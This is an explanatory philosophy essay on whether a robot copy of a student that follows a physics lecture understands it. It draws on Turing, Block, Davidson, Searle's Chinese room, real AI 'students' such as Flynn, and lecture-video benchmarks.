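# Would a robot that followed a lecture understand it, and why do people disagree?

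## The case of the silicon classmate

Whether a machine could understand what people tell it is an old question in the philosophy of mind, which studies what thoughts and experiences are and how they relate to bodies and brains. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked the broader question of whether machines can think. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) quotes a passage in which Turing describes one way to make a thinking machine, which is to give it the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it to understand and speak English. He wrote that this process "could follow the normal teaching of a child." Philosophers have argued ever since about what would count as success. More recently, some have joined psychologists in running experiments on when ordinary people think a machine has a mind.

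The silicon classmate is an imagined robot copy of a student, made of silicon and metal, that behaves in class as the student does. Both kinds of work are relevant to this case.

A teacher explains to a class of fourteen-year-olds that there are seasons because the Earth's axis leans by about 23 degrees, which gives each hemisphere a higher sun and longer days for half the year. Tom writes this down, but something bothers him, and he asks why the coldest weeks usually come in January if the shortest day falls in December. (Land and sea go on losing more heat than they gain for some weeks afterwards.) Later, in the exam, he has to describe the seasons on a planet whose axis stands upright. He writes that there would be none, then adds that if the orbit were elongated enough, both hemispheres would have summer at the same time. The teacher gives him full marks and has no doubt that he understood.

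In the second version of the lesson, a robot sits in Tom's chair. It takes the same notes, asks the same question about January at the same moment, and hands in the same exam paper, including the afterthought. Some people think the robot obviously understood the lesson, since it did everything that convinced the teacher that Tom had. Others grant that it got everything right but still feel that there is nobody in there to understand it.

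Philosophers have already imagined similar robots. William Lycan's android Harry, who appears in the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), looks entirely lifelike and has the behavioural range of a talented adult of the late twentieth century. But Harry isn't a copy of a particular person, whereas the silicon classmate can be compared directly with Tom. Anyone who says that Tom understands the lecture and the robot doesn't has to point to a difference other than performance.

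### Three ways to build the copy

So far only the copy's outward conduct is fixed, and very different machines would fit.

The least demanding is a *behavioural duplicate*, something that responds outwardly as Tom would in every situation, whatever goes on inside it. A recording of Tom could reproduce one lesson perfectly, and a present-day chatbot could pass the exam, but neither is a behavioural duplicate, because neither would do what Tom would do if the fire alarm rang or a friend passed him a note. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, consider hypothetical robots of silicon and steel that meet this standard. They describe it as "exactly the same patterns of dispositions to peripheral behavior", meaning everything the robot would do or say in any circumstances, as seen from outside.

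The definition leaves open what happens inside the copy. Tom asked his question about January because two of his beliefs seemed to clash. The copy might ask it because of the same sort of clash, or because a gigantic table pairs each possible history of sights and sounds with a stored reply. Nobody could build such a table, but the definition doesn't rule it out. It also doesn't rule out a hidden operator who knows Tom very well and works the robot by radio.

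A *functional duplicate* must also match Tom internally, but only in that its inner states cause one another, and cause behaviour, in the same pattern as his. The giant table no longer qualifies. Tom's belief about short days and his belief about cold weeks together produce puzzlement, which makes him raise his arm, and the copy must have states that are related in the same way.

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is fixed by its causal role and not by the material that fills the role. Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, recounts an example that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978, in which billions of tiny people organise themselves into a functional duplicate of a human brain and operate a robot body. Block expected readers to feel that this robot would lack consciousness, and he cautiously took that feeling as a reason to doubt functionalism.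 It is also unclear how detailed the functional match has to be. Two machines might have all the same beliefs as Tom but differ in every step in between.

A *neuron-level replica* is a functional duplicate that copies the brain neuron by neuron. An artificial part does the job of each neuron, receiving and sending the same signals that the neuron would have. This leaves open whether passing signals is a neuron's whole job. Neurons are also living cells that burn sugar, repair themselves and are exposed to hormones. Anyone who thinks that some of this matters to the mind will object that the replica leaves it out.

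Each of these machines meets a stricter standard than the one before. Every neuron-level replica is a functional duplicate, and every functional duplicate is a behavioural one if it has a body like Tom's. The reverse does not hold, so an argument that one machine lacks understanding may not apply to the others. For example, even if a giant table understands nothing, the replica might still understand the lecture. The same caution applies to John Searle's Chinese room, the best-known argument that a program can give the right answers without understanding them.

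The descriptions of all three machines leave the copy's past open. Adleberg also describes Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of Davidson that comes into being when lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp. Swampman behaves just as Davidson does, but Davidson denied that it could recognise his friends, because "it never cognized anything in the first place." If he was right, a copy of Tom that left the workshop last night may not mean by "winter" what Tom means, because it has never lived through one. This worry doesn't depend on silicon, since Swampman is flesh and blood. The easiest way to set it aside is to suppose that the copy has been in the class all year.

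### Experience, function and living tissue

When people say that there is nobody in there, they usually have *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience, in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses the stock phrase that there is "something it is like" to be the thing that has it. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel defines the concept by examples because he thinks any attempt to break it into components would assume answers to questions still in dispute. His examples include seeing black text on a page, a headache, a tune played in the head, a sudden fright on the road and a dream. He excludes the growth of one's fingernails and one's standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" when nobody is asking. The last example matters for lessons because, for most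 of the day, Tom does not consciously experience most of what he knows about the seasons.

On the *biological view*, some mental states depend on properties of living tissue that a program or a silicon part need not have. People who hold this view can deny that even the neuron-level replica understands, but only if understanding is one of those states or requires one. That might not be the case. For example, a person could believe that pain needs living tissue but that grasping why January is cold does not.

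Functionalists are less generous to machines than they may seem. They have to credit a functional duplicate of Tom with whatever understanding he has, even in the case with the tiny people, but not a duplicate that only matches his behaviour by looking up responses in a table.

### The copy and its judges

Suppose the school polls the class, and 22 of 30 pupils say that the copy did not understand the lesson. Turing raised the problem of what such a poll would show at the start of his 1950 paper. He wrote that if the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" settled what they mean, we would have to find out whether machines can think by a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

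The school can still learn something about the pupils from the poll. A *mind attribution* is a judgement that something has a mental state, whether or not it does. Researchers can study these judgements without knowing whether any machine has mental states. In one experiment that Scientific American describes, the philosopher Bryce Huebner told participants about a robot that acted exactly like a human and asked about its mental states. The answers are data about the participants and do not settle whether the copy understands, since that does not depend on what people think.

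The two inquiries are still connected, because philosophers use people's reactions as evidence. An *intuition*, roughly as Adleberg uses the word, is an inclination to judge a case one way without being aware of the reasons. The feeling that nobody is in there is a typical example. Adleberg describes an argument often built on such intuitions: if a certain theory of mind were true, this system would be conscious; intuitively it is not; so the theory is false. The second step is an intuition, so its source matters. If the class changed its verdict when the school replaced the copy's steel face with a rubber one, the verdict would be a poor guide to what goes on inside the copy. It could still be correct, because people sometimes reach the truth for bad reasons.

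### Machines that have enrolled

Universities have admitted machines to real courses, but none comes close to the imagined copy. The best-known early case is Bina48, a talking robot with only a head and shoulders. It took a philosophy course at Notre Dame de Namur University in California in the autumn of 2017 and was, according to VOA Learning English's *World's First Robot College Student Learns About Love*, the first robot with artificial intelligence to complete a college class. The Terasem Movement Foundation, which was behind the robot, stores records of people's thoughts, opinions and memories in what it calls "Mindfiles". Its founder, Martine Rothblatt, began by studying whether technology could keep a mind alive after the body's death. In 2007 the foundation asked Hanson Robotics to design a program around the Mindfile of Rothblatt's wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt.

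Bina48 took the course, Philosophy of Love, alongside 31 human students. At the end, it gave a presentation with one of them on biological, sociological and intellectual representations of love. Bruce Duncan, the foundation's managing director, argued that the robot expressed some understanding of the world around it and had "sort of an awareness of her own identity". William Barry, who taught the course, was more reserved, and his view is close to the one many people take of the silicon classmate. He and the students accepted that Bina48 could never feel love, and they were pleased that it could tell different kinds of love apart.

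As a copy, Bina48 fell far short of even the least demanding of the three duplicates. It held as many of one woman's thoughts, opinions and memories as she could supply, but those do not determine how she would answer a question she had never considered. VOA adds that the robot's mind did not work exactly as a human mind does, and that its technology was not the most advanced available even then.

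Later projects no longer tried to copy a particular person. Ferris State University's *Ferris State Exploring Development of Artificial Intelligence by Creating Two Virtual Students* announced two AI freshmen, Ann and Fry, who were to join classes and complete assignments in spring 2024. Before the pilot had properly begun, Inside Higher Ed reported that human students had helped build them by answering questions about topics such as their own anxieties and first day on campus.

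Flynn, an AI system, is the best documented of the recent cases. Two students at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, built it and put it through the admission process for their own digital art programme in February 2025. It submitted a portfolio, sat an interview and was admitted. The head of the department told Min (2025), in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university*, that no rule required students to be human, "because nobody gave that a thought". Flynn joined some classes from March, before its formal enrolment that autumn. The makers' own site, Malpractice's *WHO WE ARE*, also lists a guest semester at a German film university in 2026.

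*Meet Flynn* (Wu, 2025) lists the parts Flynn uses to follow a lecture. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes the words. A voice tool speaks them, an image generator makes the artwork, and a database serves as memory. Somebody has to set Flynn up on a laptop or tablet for each class. Kristler told Min that Flynn then processes everything it hears and stores the result in the database, and that it talks only when prompted, because otherwise it would distract people. So Flynn could not speak up on its own, as Tom did when he put up his hand about January.

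It is also hard to tell how much of Flynn's conduct is its own. The department's page at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, *Flynn's Memory Diary*, describes the system's online diary as a record of "moments of understanding, confusion, and insight". But Kristler and Ratajczyk told Wu that they select its images and adjust its instructions and memory, and the lecturer Anika Meier writes in *DIGITAL ORIGINALS* that the diary comes from conversations the two makers have with Flynn every evening. A diary produced this way is very weak evidence that the machine understands. In un Projects' *DEATH TO FLYNN / LONG LIVE FLYNN*, the artist Xanthe Dobbie calls Flynn a "clever metafiction". The makers told Dobbie that callers to the public phone line reached a weaker model than the one reserved for journalists and curators.

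Flynn has been more revealing about the people around it. Wu reports that one student used it as a therapist, another tried to make it fall in love with her, and others worried about their privacy. When callers told Flynn that it was not real, its diary entries turned sad, and Kristler told Min that Flynn did "take this to heart". These people seem to have attributed a mind to Flynn, though some may have been playing.

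In September 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted Xueba 01, a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, to a four-year doctoral programme. In Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025), one of its supervisors says she might explain a character's background and motives to the robot, which would interpret her guidance and propose ideas for a performance. Her co-supervisor concedes that its movements still lack smoothness. Einstein, by contrast, was a software agent meant to attend in a student's place. Its maker, Companion, promised it would watch lectures, join discussions and submit homework, according to Futurism. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that it went offline within days of its launch in February 2026.

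In June 2026 a school that trains and certifies robots for jobs opened in Hangzhou with a first intake of thirty machines. People's Daily's *看机器人在课堂学会啥* (2026) shows that by October a guide robot was explaining things to visitors there. The school's research team has added a layer of logical reasoning to the usual robot software. *从“背答案”到“会解题” 国内首个机器人学校开学了* (Sun, Zhou and He, 2026) describes the result in classroom terms, saying that robots that used to recite answers from memory can now work problems out.

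## What counts as understanding a lecture

The difference between reciting answers and working problems out applies to human pupils as much as to the robots in Hangzhou. It is easiest to see when the answers are numbers, so suppose Tom's class has moved on from the seasons to falling bodies.

The teacher drops a steel ball and explains that, if air resistance is small enough to ignore, the ball's speed grows by 9.8 metres per second in every second of the fall. Physicists call this rate g, the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds the ball is moving at a speed of gt. Since it started from rest and sped up steadily, its average speed was half of that, ½gt, and multiplying the average speed by the time gives the distance fallen:

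d = ½gt²

The teacher also writes on the board that the ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two, 44.1 in three and 78.4 in four. Tom follows the reasoning, but Ella gets lost at "average speed" and memorises the four results instead.

### Questions that separate the two pupils

If the teacher asks how far the ball falls in three seconds, both pupils write 44.1 metres, and Ella may well be quicker. Asking them to explain the lesson in their own words is not a much better way to tell them apart. Ella can see from her numbers that the ball covers more ground in each second than in the one before, and she can say so in as many ways as the teacher likes. With a little more effort, she could memorise Tom's explanation too.

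Ella has more trouble with a time that is not on the board. For 2.5 seconds, Tom squares 2.5 to get 6.25, multiplies by 4.9 and answers 30.6 metres. The best Ella can do is average her results for two and three seconds. That gives about 31.9 metres, which is more than a metre too far, because the distance grows with the square of the time rather than at a constant rate. For six seconds, Tom gets 176.4 metres, but Ella has no pair of results to average.

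But a pupil who had memorised the formula without knowing where it comes from would also get both of these right. To detect this, the teacher has to change the situation. Suppose someone throws the ball downwards at 3 metres per second instead of dropping it. The formula on the board now gives the wrong answer. Tom knows that the extra 3 metres per second lasts for the whole fall, so he adds 7.5 metres to his earlier result and gets 38.1 metres.

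Or suppose gravity were half as strong. Asking how far the ball would fall in 2.5 seconds is a poor test, because anyone might guess that half the gravity means half the distance and correctly answer 15.3 metres. It is better to ask how long the ball would take to fall 19.6 metres, which takes two seconds on Earth. Tom solves the equation for t and gets about 2.8 seconds, since the time depends on the square root of gravity. Someone guessing might assume that half the gravity means twice the time, and answer four.

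Ella is less far behind than this suggests. If she subtracts each distance from the next, she finds that the ball covers 4.9, 14.7, 24.5 and 34.3 metres in successive seconds, and that each figure is 9.8 more than the last. Her table already contained the law, and noticing this pattern would be a first step towards understanding it.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, turn the same contrast into a puzzle about two imaginary machines. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observations of how far an object fell in various times. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%. The figures are made up, but a result like this could easily happen, because real observations include the effect of air resistance and the formula leaves it out. LOOK-UP can therefore be more accurate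 for the times on its list.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts above but disagree about which machine understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark goes by the scores and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its internal structure captures how time and distance depend on each other. More testing of the same kind would not settle this, since they disagree about whether performance *is* understanding or only evidence of it.

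To keep people from repeating the same arguments in such disputes, Chen and colleagues put every question about machine understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the thing it is supposed to understand. Both S and T need to be specified. With Flynn, the AI art student in Vienna, S could be the language model alone, the model and its database, or the model, the database and the two makers who adjust its instructions. Someone could reasonably say that the largest of these systems understands something the model alone does not. The answer can depend just as much on T, since a stenographer who takes down the physics lesson without error may understand the sentences but not the physics. LOOK-UP, if it understands anything, understands how certain objects fall under certain conditions, which is much less than understanding gravity.

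The remaining word to define is "understands". Chen and colleagues describe two main accounts of it without choosing between them. On the *ability-based account*, understanding is being able to do things such as explain, predict and apply. On the *model-based account*, it is having the right internal representation of the subject. Either account can be combined with a further requirement about causal history (how the system came by its ability or representation) or about experience, as when someone holds that nobody can understand grief without having felt it.

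### Understanding as ability

Teachers mostly behave as if the ability-based account were true. They can't look inside Tom's head, and they don't feel they need to. The account also has a respected place in philosophy. Ludwig Wittgenstein tied the meaning of a word to its use, and later writers extended the idea to understanding, so that to understand "bottle" is to be able to use the word properly in different contexts. The philosopher James Woodward holds that "grasping" or "seeing" how something works amounts to being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different, such as the question about halving gravity.

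Someone can accept this account without siding with Dr Benchmark and preferring LOOK-UP, with its 83%, because no single test covers everything an ability includes. If both machines are given a time that is missing from LOOK-UP's list, EQUATION answers and LOOK-UP cannot. Chen and colleagues point out that AI researchers already try to include test cases unlike anything in the training data, and count failure on those cases as a failure to understand.

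It is hard to judge a system's ability from a finite number of right answers. Suppose EQUATION does well on every question about objects falling in a vacuum. It might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. A question about a feather dropped in the classroom would help to decide, but the same doubt would then arise about hailstones. Also, once developers train a system to do well on a particular test, its score on that test becomes a worse guide to how well it would do at anything else.

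### Block's look-up machine

Ella's table failed because it was too short. In a 1981 paper, Ned Block, the philosopher who imagined the tiny people running a robot body, asked what we should think of a machine whose table was long enough. The machine works like the gigantic table that might be hidden inside the copy of Tom, but it only handles conversation. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every possible exchange up to a certain length.

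The list would be enormous. If the teacher could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, ten turns could go 10³⁰ different ways, and each would need its own entry. But the idea contains no contradiction, and the list would cover every question that Ella could not answer. The machine would answer 30.6 metres for 2.5 seconds and about 2.8 seconds for the fall under half gravity. A teacher could not expose it with a new case because the list already covers every case. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The machine's good answers reflect the intelligence of the programmers who wrote them.

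A defender of the ability-based account can reply that the machine does understand, and that this sounds absurd only because nobody can picture a table of that size. This is consistent, but it means that a system can understand falling bodies without ever connecting time with distance, which is hard to accept. Another reply is that the table must end somewhere, and the machine will then stop responding while Tom can continue. But Tom's life is finite too, and a table that covered eighty years of it would never run out in practice.

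A more promising approach is to add a condition about where the answers come from. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that understanding is a kind of compression, which they classify as a hybrid of the two main accounts. The equation illustrates this: one short line replaces an endless table, and whoever has the line can produce any entry when they need it. Block's machine compresses nothing. The proposal seems to identify correctly what is wrong with the machine, but accepting it means giving up the claim that only performance matters.

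AI systems have sometimes reached good answers by worse methods than their testers supposed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose the rights of a citizen for life, and BERT had to choose between the statements that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which one was correct. When the researchers changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as someone guessing.

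BERT's failure matters because the first score gave no sign of it. Until the researchers changed the test, everything they had seen was compatible with BERT following the arguments. BERT is long out of date, though, and its failure is not evidence of what the systems of 2026 can do.

The same exam can be good evidence that Tom understands physics and weaker evidence that a machine does. No fourteen-year-old could memorise enough tables to get through a varied physics paper, so a pupil who passes has almost certainly understood something. The teacher relies on this limit on human memory without thinking about it. A language model that has processed hundreds of billions of words does not share the limit, and Mitchell and Krakauer argue that tests suited to people may therefore be unsuited to such models. Before treating a robot's full marks as equally good evidence of understanding, somebody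 has to rule out the other ways it could have got them.

### Looking inside

On the model-based account, understanding depends on what a system represents internally, which the exam does not test directly. LOOK-UP and EQUATION may give identical answers over some range, but only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. AI researchers usually call this a *world model*, an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents, as a map preserves the layout of a town.

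Having a representation of something isn't enough to understand it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The model-based account therefore also has to require that the person use the representation correctly, which is an idea from the rival account.

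It is also not obvious that the representation has to be true. Tom's equation describes a ball falling in a vacuum, but the balls in his classroom fall through air. Some philosophers think examples like this show that a false representation can bring understanding. Others reply that any understanding it brings comes from its accurate parts. Either way, Tom is better off knowing that his equation leaves out air resistance, because otherwise he won't understand why the feather falls slowly.

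Researchers can look inside a machine in a way they can't with a pupil. In one study that Chen and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a picture of the board or the rules. They then recovered the state of the board using probes, which are small programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. When they altered this internal board state, the network's choice of moves changed to match. This second step matters because a probe alone might pick up information that the network carries but never uses.

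Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues got a different result when they trained a model on routes through Manhattan and asked it for driving directions. The directions were accurate 99% of the time, Vafa explains in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* But when the team used the model's output to reconstruct its map of Manhattan, they found roads that do not exist, some running diagonally across the grid and others jumping over Central Park. Vafa concluded that the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan."

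The teacher could use Vafa's method on Ella. Every answer about a dropped ball implies a value for the strength of gravity, which is 2d divided by t². Tom's answers always imply 9.8. Ella's do too at whole seconds, but her halfway guesses imply 10.9 at one and a half seconds, 10.2 at two and a half and 10.0 at three and a half, as if gravity got stronger between whole seconds. None of her answers looks very wrong alone. The inconsistency shows up only when the teacher compares them, just as the problem with Vafa's model showed up in the map and not in any one route.

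A system trained only on sequences can form a usable model of what lies behind them, but another can perform almost perfectly without forming a coherent one. Both networks were trained for a single narrow task, so neither result carries over to the general systems of 2026. Vafa thinks that large language models sometimes seem to have a working grasp of physics. They can say in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and a patch of grass, although that question was presumably not in their training data. In the same article, he thought that their world models were still lacking and that better ways to measure them had to come first. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how accurate or general a world model must be to count as understanding.

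### A copy made this morning

None of this depends on how a pupil came to know things, though some philosophers think it should. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, however good the likeness, because the ant has no connection with him.

Chen and colleagues describe an AI therapist that learns about a patient called Alex over many sessions. The program has never dealt with another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. It seems right to say that the program understands Alex and wrong to say that it understands Alex B., but only its past sessions connect it to Alex rather than Alex B. Its internal state is the same whichever patient we ask about, and it would handle both equally well.

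One test of how far to take this idea is Swampman, the double of Davidson created by a lightning strike. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise his friends, and could not mean what he meant by "house" because it had not learned the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning. Now suppose that the copy of Tom, finished this morning, raises its hand this afternoon and says that gravity makes the ball speed up. If Davidson was right, one might conclude that "gravity" is so far only a noise the copy makes.

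But unlike Swampman, who resembles Davidson by coincidence, the copy resembles Tom because the engineers built it by measuring him. If Tom had misunderstood gravity, the copy would misunderstand it in the same way. A causal chain runs from falling objects through Tom's lessons to the copy, and such chains are often enough for meaning. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can talk about him because they learned his name from others, who had learned it from others before them. Some philosophers say the same about language models, which learn from texts by people who had contact with the things they wrote about.

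Others think a borrowed connection is not enough for understanding. Critics of the argument about language models say that a speaker must have perceived and handled things, or must intend to communicate, and that these models do neither. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not." Specialists split almost evenly in a 2022 survey reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, in which 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense. The copy is better placed than such a model because it has eyes and hands and has been subject to gravity since it was switched on.

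A bolder reply is that even Swampman understands. Suppose it takes a job as an engineer and correctly calculates how long a loose bolt will take to reach the street. Its supposed lack of meaning has no effect on anything it does, so it is hard to say what it is missing. The case of the two Alexes weakens this argument, because it suggests that what a state is about can vary without affecting conduct. But that case involves recognising a friend, which means identifying someone one has met before, so a being without a past can't do it. Working out how long a bolt takes to fall involves no such reference to one's own past.

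Even on Davidson's view, the copy's words would not stay meaningless for long, because it would gain a history of its own as it dropped things, listened to the teacher and was corrected. No one can say when in the term its words would start to mean something, which is awkward for a theory that treats the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing as so large.

History also can't fully explain understanding. LOOK-UP's entries may come from careful measurements of real falling objects, which would give it an excellent causal connection to them, but it still doesn't understand gravity. History helps to settle what a thought is about, but how well the thinker understands that thing depends on having an ability or a model. Chen and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has developed the historical approach into a general account of understanding. The objection from history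 is therefore weak in the case of the copy made this morning, since it depends on assuming both that meaning requires a past and that a past inherited from Tom doesn't count.

### Machines that sit through lectures

Researchers now test AI systems on recorded lectures, and the best-known test includes questions very like the one about 2.5 seconds. *Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has 300 college-level teaching videos in 30 subjects, averaging about eight and a half minutes, with three questions for each video. The perception question is about something that appeared on the screen or that the lecturer said. The comprehension question often repeats a worked problem with a new number. In one physics video, for example, the lecturer calculates the flight time of a projectile launched at 25 degrees, and the system has to calculate it for 30 degrees. For the adaptation question, the system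 has to apply the method to an unfamiliar case, such as a different electrical waveform from the one analysed in the lecture.

Hu and colleagues gave the same test to senior undergraduates, who could use their notes but not search the internet. The students averaged 74.4% overall and 60.3% on the adaptation questions. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 65.8% overall.

Several models have since scored above the students' average. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gives 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reproduces a table that the Chinese developer Qwen published in August 2026. The table gives 88.7% for Qwen's own Qwen3.8-Max, 85.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 75.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. For the newer Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind reports results on a different video test, LVBench, on which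 Gemini 4 Neon scores 89.0%.

However, a high score doesn't show that the system learned anything from the lecture, because its training may already have covered the material. *WeMM-Video* (2026) includes a comparison on silent video in which open-source models score up to 79.6% on Video-MMMU. Without sound, those models had to rely on their training and on what was on screen, such as slides.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure learning separately by having students and models attempt the adaptation questions before and after watching the video. The students gained 33.1%, compared with 15.6% for GPT-4o and 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers gave two models a transcript of the lecture, the models improved on perception and comprehension but got worse at adaptation. Those models are now old, but in the conference version of the paper, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) still report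 a substantial gap between human learners and models. They argue for judging models by what they gain from a video as well as by their final accuracy.

A small gain is not a sign of poor understanding, though, since a physics professor who sat in on Tom's lesson would understand all of it and gain nothing. The gain shows whether a system can learn from a lecture, while the final score is a better guide to whether it can use the material. People who ask whether a robot "followed" the lecture may mean either. Following a lecture also involves more than answering questions afterwards. *LEMON* (2026), a newer test based on videos from 29 science and technology courses, focuses on how speech, images and text fit together as the lecture goes on.

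How much these scores show depends on the account of understanding. If understanding is ability, the comprehension and adaptation questions test it directly, and a score in the high eighties is a strong reason to credit a system with much of what it takes to understand college lectures. The questions don't test everything Tom can do, such as interrupting to ask about January. If understanding means having internal models, the scores are indirect evidence. The question with the new launch angle rules out a stored answer to the original problem, but finding out what the system uses instead would take something like the Othello probes or Vafa's map. The scores provide no evidence about whether a system has the right causal history or any experience.

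### What each account implies about the silicon classmate

On the ability-based account, the silicon classmate understands the lecture exactly as well as Tom does. It is at least a behavioural duplicate, so it would answer every question he would, including those the teacher never thinks of asking. A real chatbot would need repeated testing to show that it understands, but the copy meets the account's standard by definition. This is true even if the copy contains only a gigantic lookup table, and anyone who can't accept that should reject the account in its pure form.

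On the model-based account, somebody has to look inside the copy to tell whether it understands the lecture. If they find the table, it doesn't. If they find a radio link to a hidden operator, the operator may understand, and perhaps the robot and operator together do, but the robot alone does not. A functional duplicate does understand, provided it matches Tom in enough detail. Tom's grasp of falling bodies consists of states that connect speed, time and distance and that lead him to his answers, so the duplicate must share those connections and not just his conclusions. The neuron-level replica also understands, unless there is some reason why only living tissue can represent anything.

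If understanding requires a certain causal history, a copy that has been in the class all year already has it. A copy that left the workshop this morning has only the history it inherited from Tom, but there is a fair case that this is enough. On Davidson's view, only a copy that came about by accident would clearly fail, and even that copy could begin to acquire the missing history in its first lesson.

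If understanding also requires experience, we can't say whether the copy understands the lecture until we know whether it has experiences. Neither full marks in the exam nor the discovery of a correct model of falling bodies inside it would settle that.

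## Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding

Block's look-up machine gives good answers in the wrong way. The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* that no program, however much better, could give them in the right way. He was arguing against a view he named *strong AI*, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program also explains how people understand them. He did not object to *weak AI*, which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

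Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader would say he didn't. The program could answer such questions too, because it had a representation of what people know about restaurants.

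### Inside the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes, which is all he means by calling them *formal*. Finally, he gets a third batch and more rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program.

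After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers without the rules. To them, his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He does everything a computer would do to run the program, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

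The English stories are important to the argument because the man knows from them what it is like to understand a story, so he is well placed to notice that he doesn't understand the Chinese ones. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he thought the computer's understanding was zero.

The argument also challenges the model-based account. Suppose someone hands the man a question in Chinese about how far a ball falls in 2.5 seconds. By following the rules, he might carry out the same steps as EQUATION, the machine that calculates the distance from the formula, and hand back the symbols for 30.6 metres. He could do this without realising that he had done any arithmetic, let alone that it was about a ball.

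### The argument in premises

In January 1990 Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out more formally:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Tom's thought about winter is about winter.
3. Form alone does not supply content.
4. So running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

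Philosophers call the form of symbols *syntax* and their meaning *semantics*. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, since the man has the complete syntax but no semantics.

Hardly anyone denies that Tom has thoughts about winter, but people disagree about what having such thoughts consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Daniel Dennett holds that we attribute contents to people, animals and machines because this lets us predict their behaviour, and that there is no deeper kind of content that a machine could lack. If he is right, the silicon classmate has as much content as Tom, since the same attributions predict both equally well. Searle, by contrast, thought that Tom's thoughts would be about winter even if nobody ever interpreted them.

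The first premise is true of a program printed on paper, but the classmate is a machine running a program. David Chalmers made the point with a parody of the argument: recipes are formal, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. Searle answered this kind of objection by saying that a running computer does have physical effects, such as heat and a humming noise, but strong AI treats them as irrelevant. If the heat of the chips helped produce understanding, the program alone would not be enough.

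That point is fair but incomplete, because a program also determines which of the machine's physical states cause which others. Dennett thinks that arranging those causes is what could give something a mind. We can't tell whether he is wrong from the premise that programs are formal.

Searle regarded the third premise as a logical truth. He illustrated it by imagining that the man treats the symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window takes them for predictions about the stock market. Nothing about the shapes makes either reading the correct one. Georges Rey objects that symbols can have a meaning even if the rules for handling them never mention it. For example, a librarian can shelve books by colour alone, and the books will still be about things. Searle would reply that books get their meaning from people, and that any meaning in a computer is borrowed in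 the same way. The question is then whether a machine's states could mean something without an interpreter. They might get meaning from their connections with the world, for instance, which the man's symbols seem to lack.

### The system and its parts

According to the *systems reply*, the man understands no Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes, and the whole system does understand it. He corresponds to the classmate's processor. Expecting him to understand Chinese would be like expecting one small part of Tom's brain to understand the seasons.

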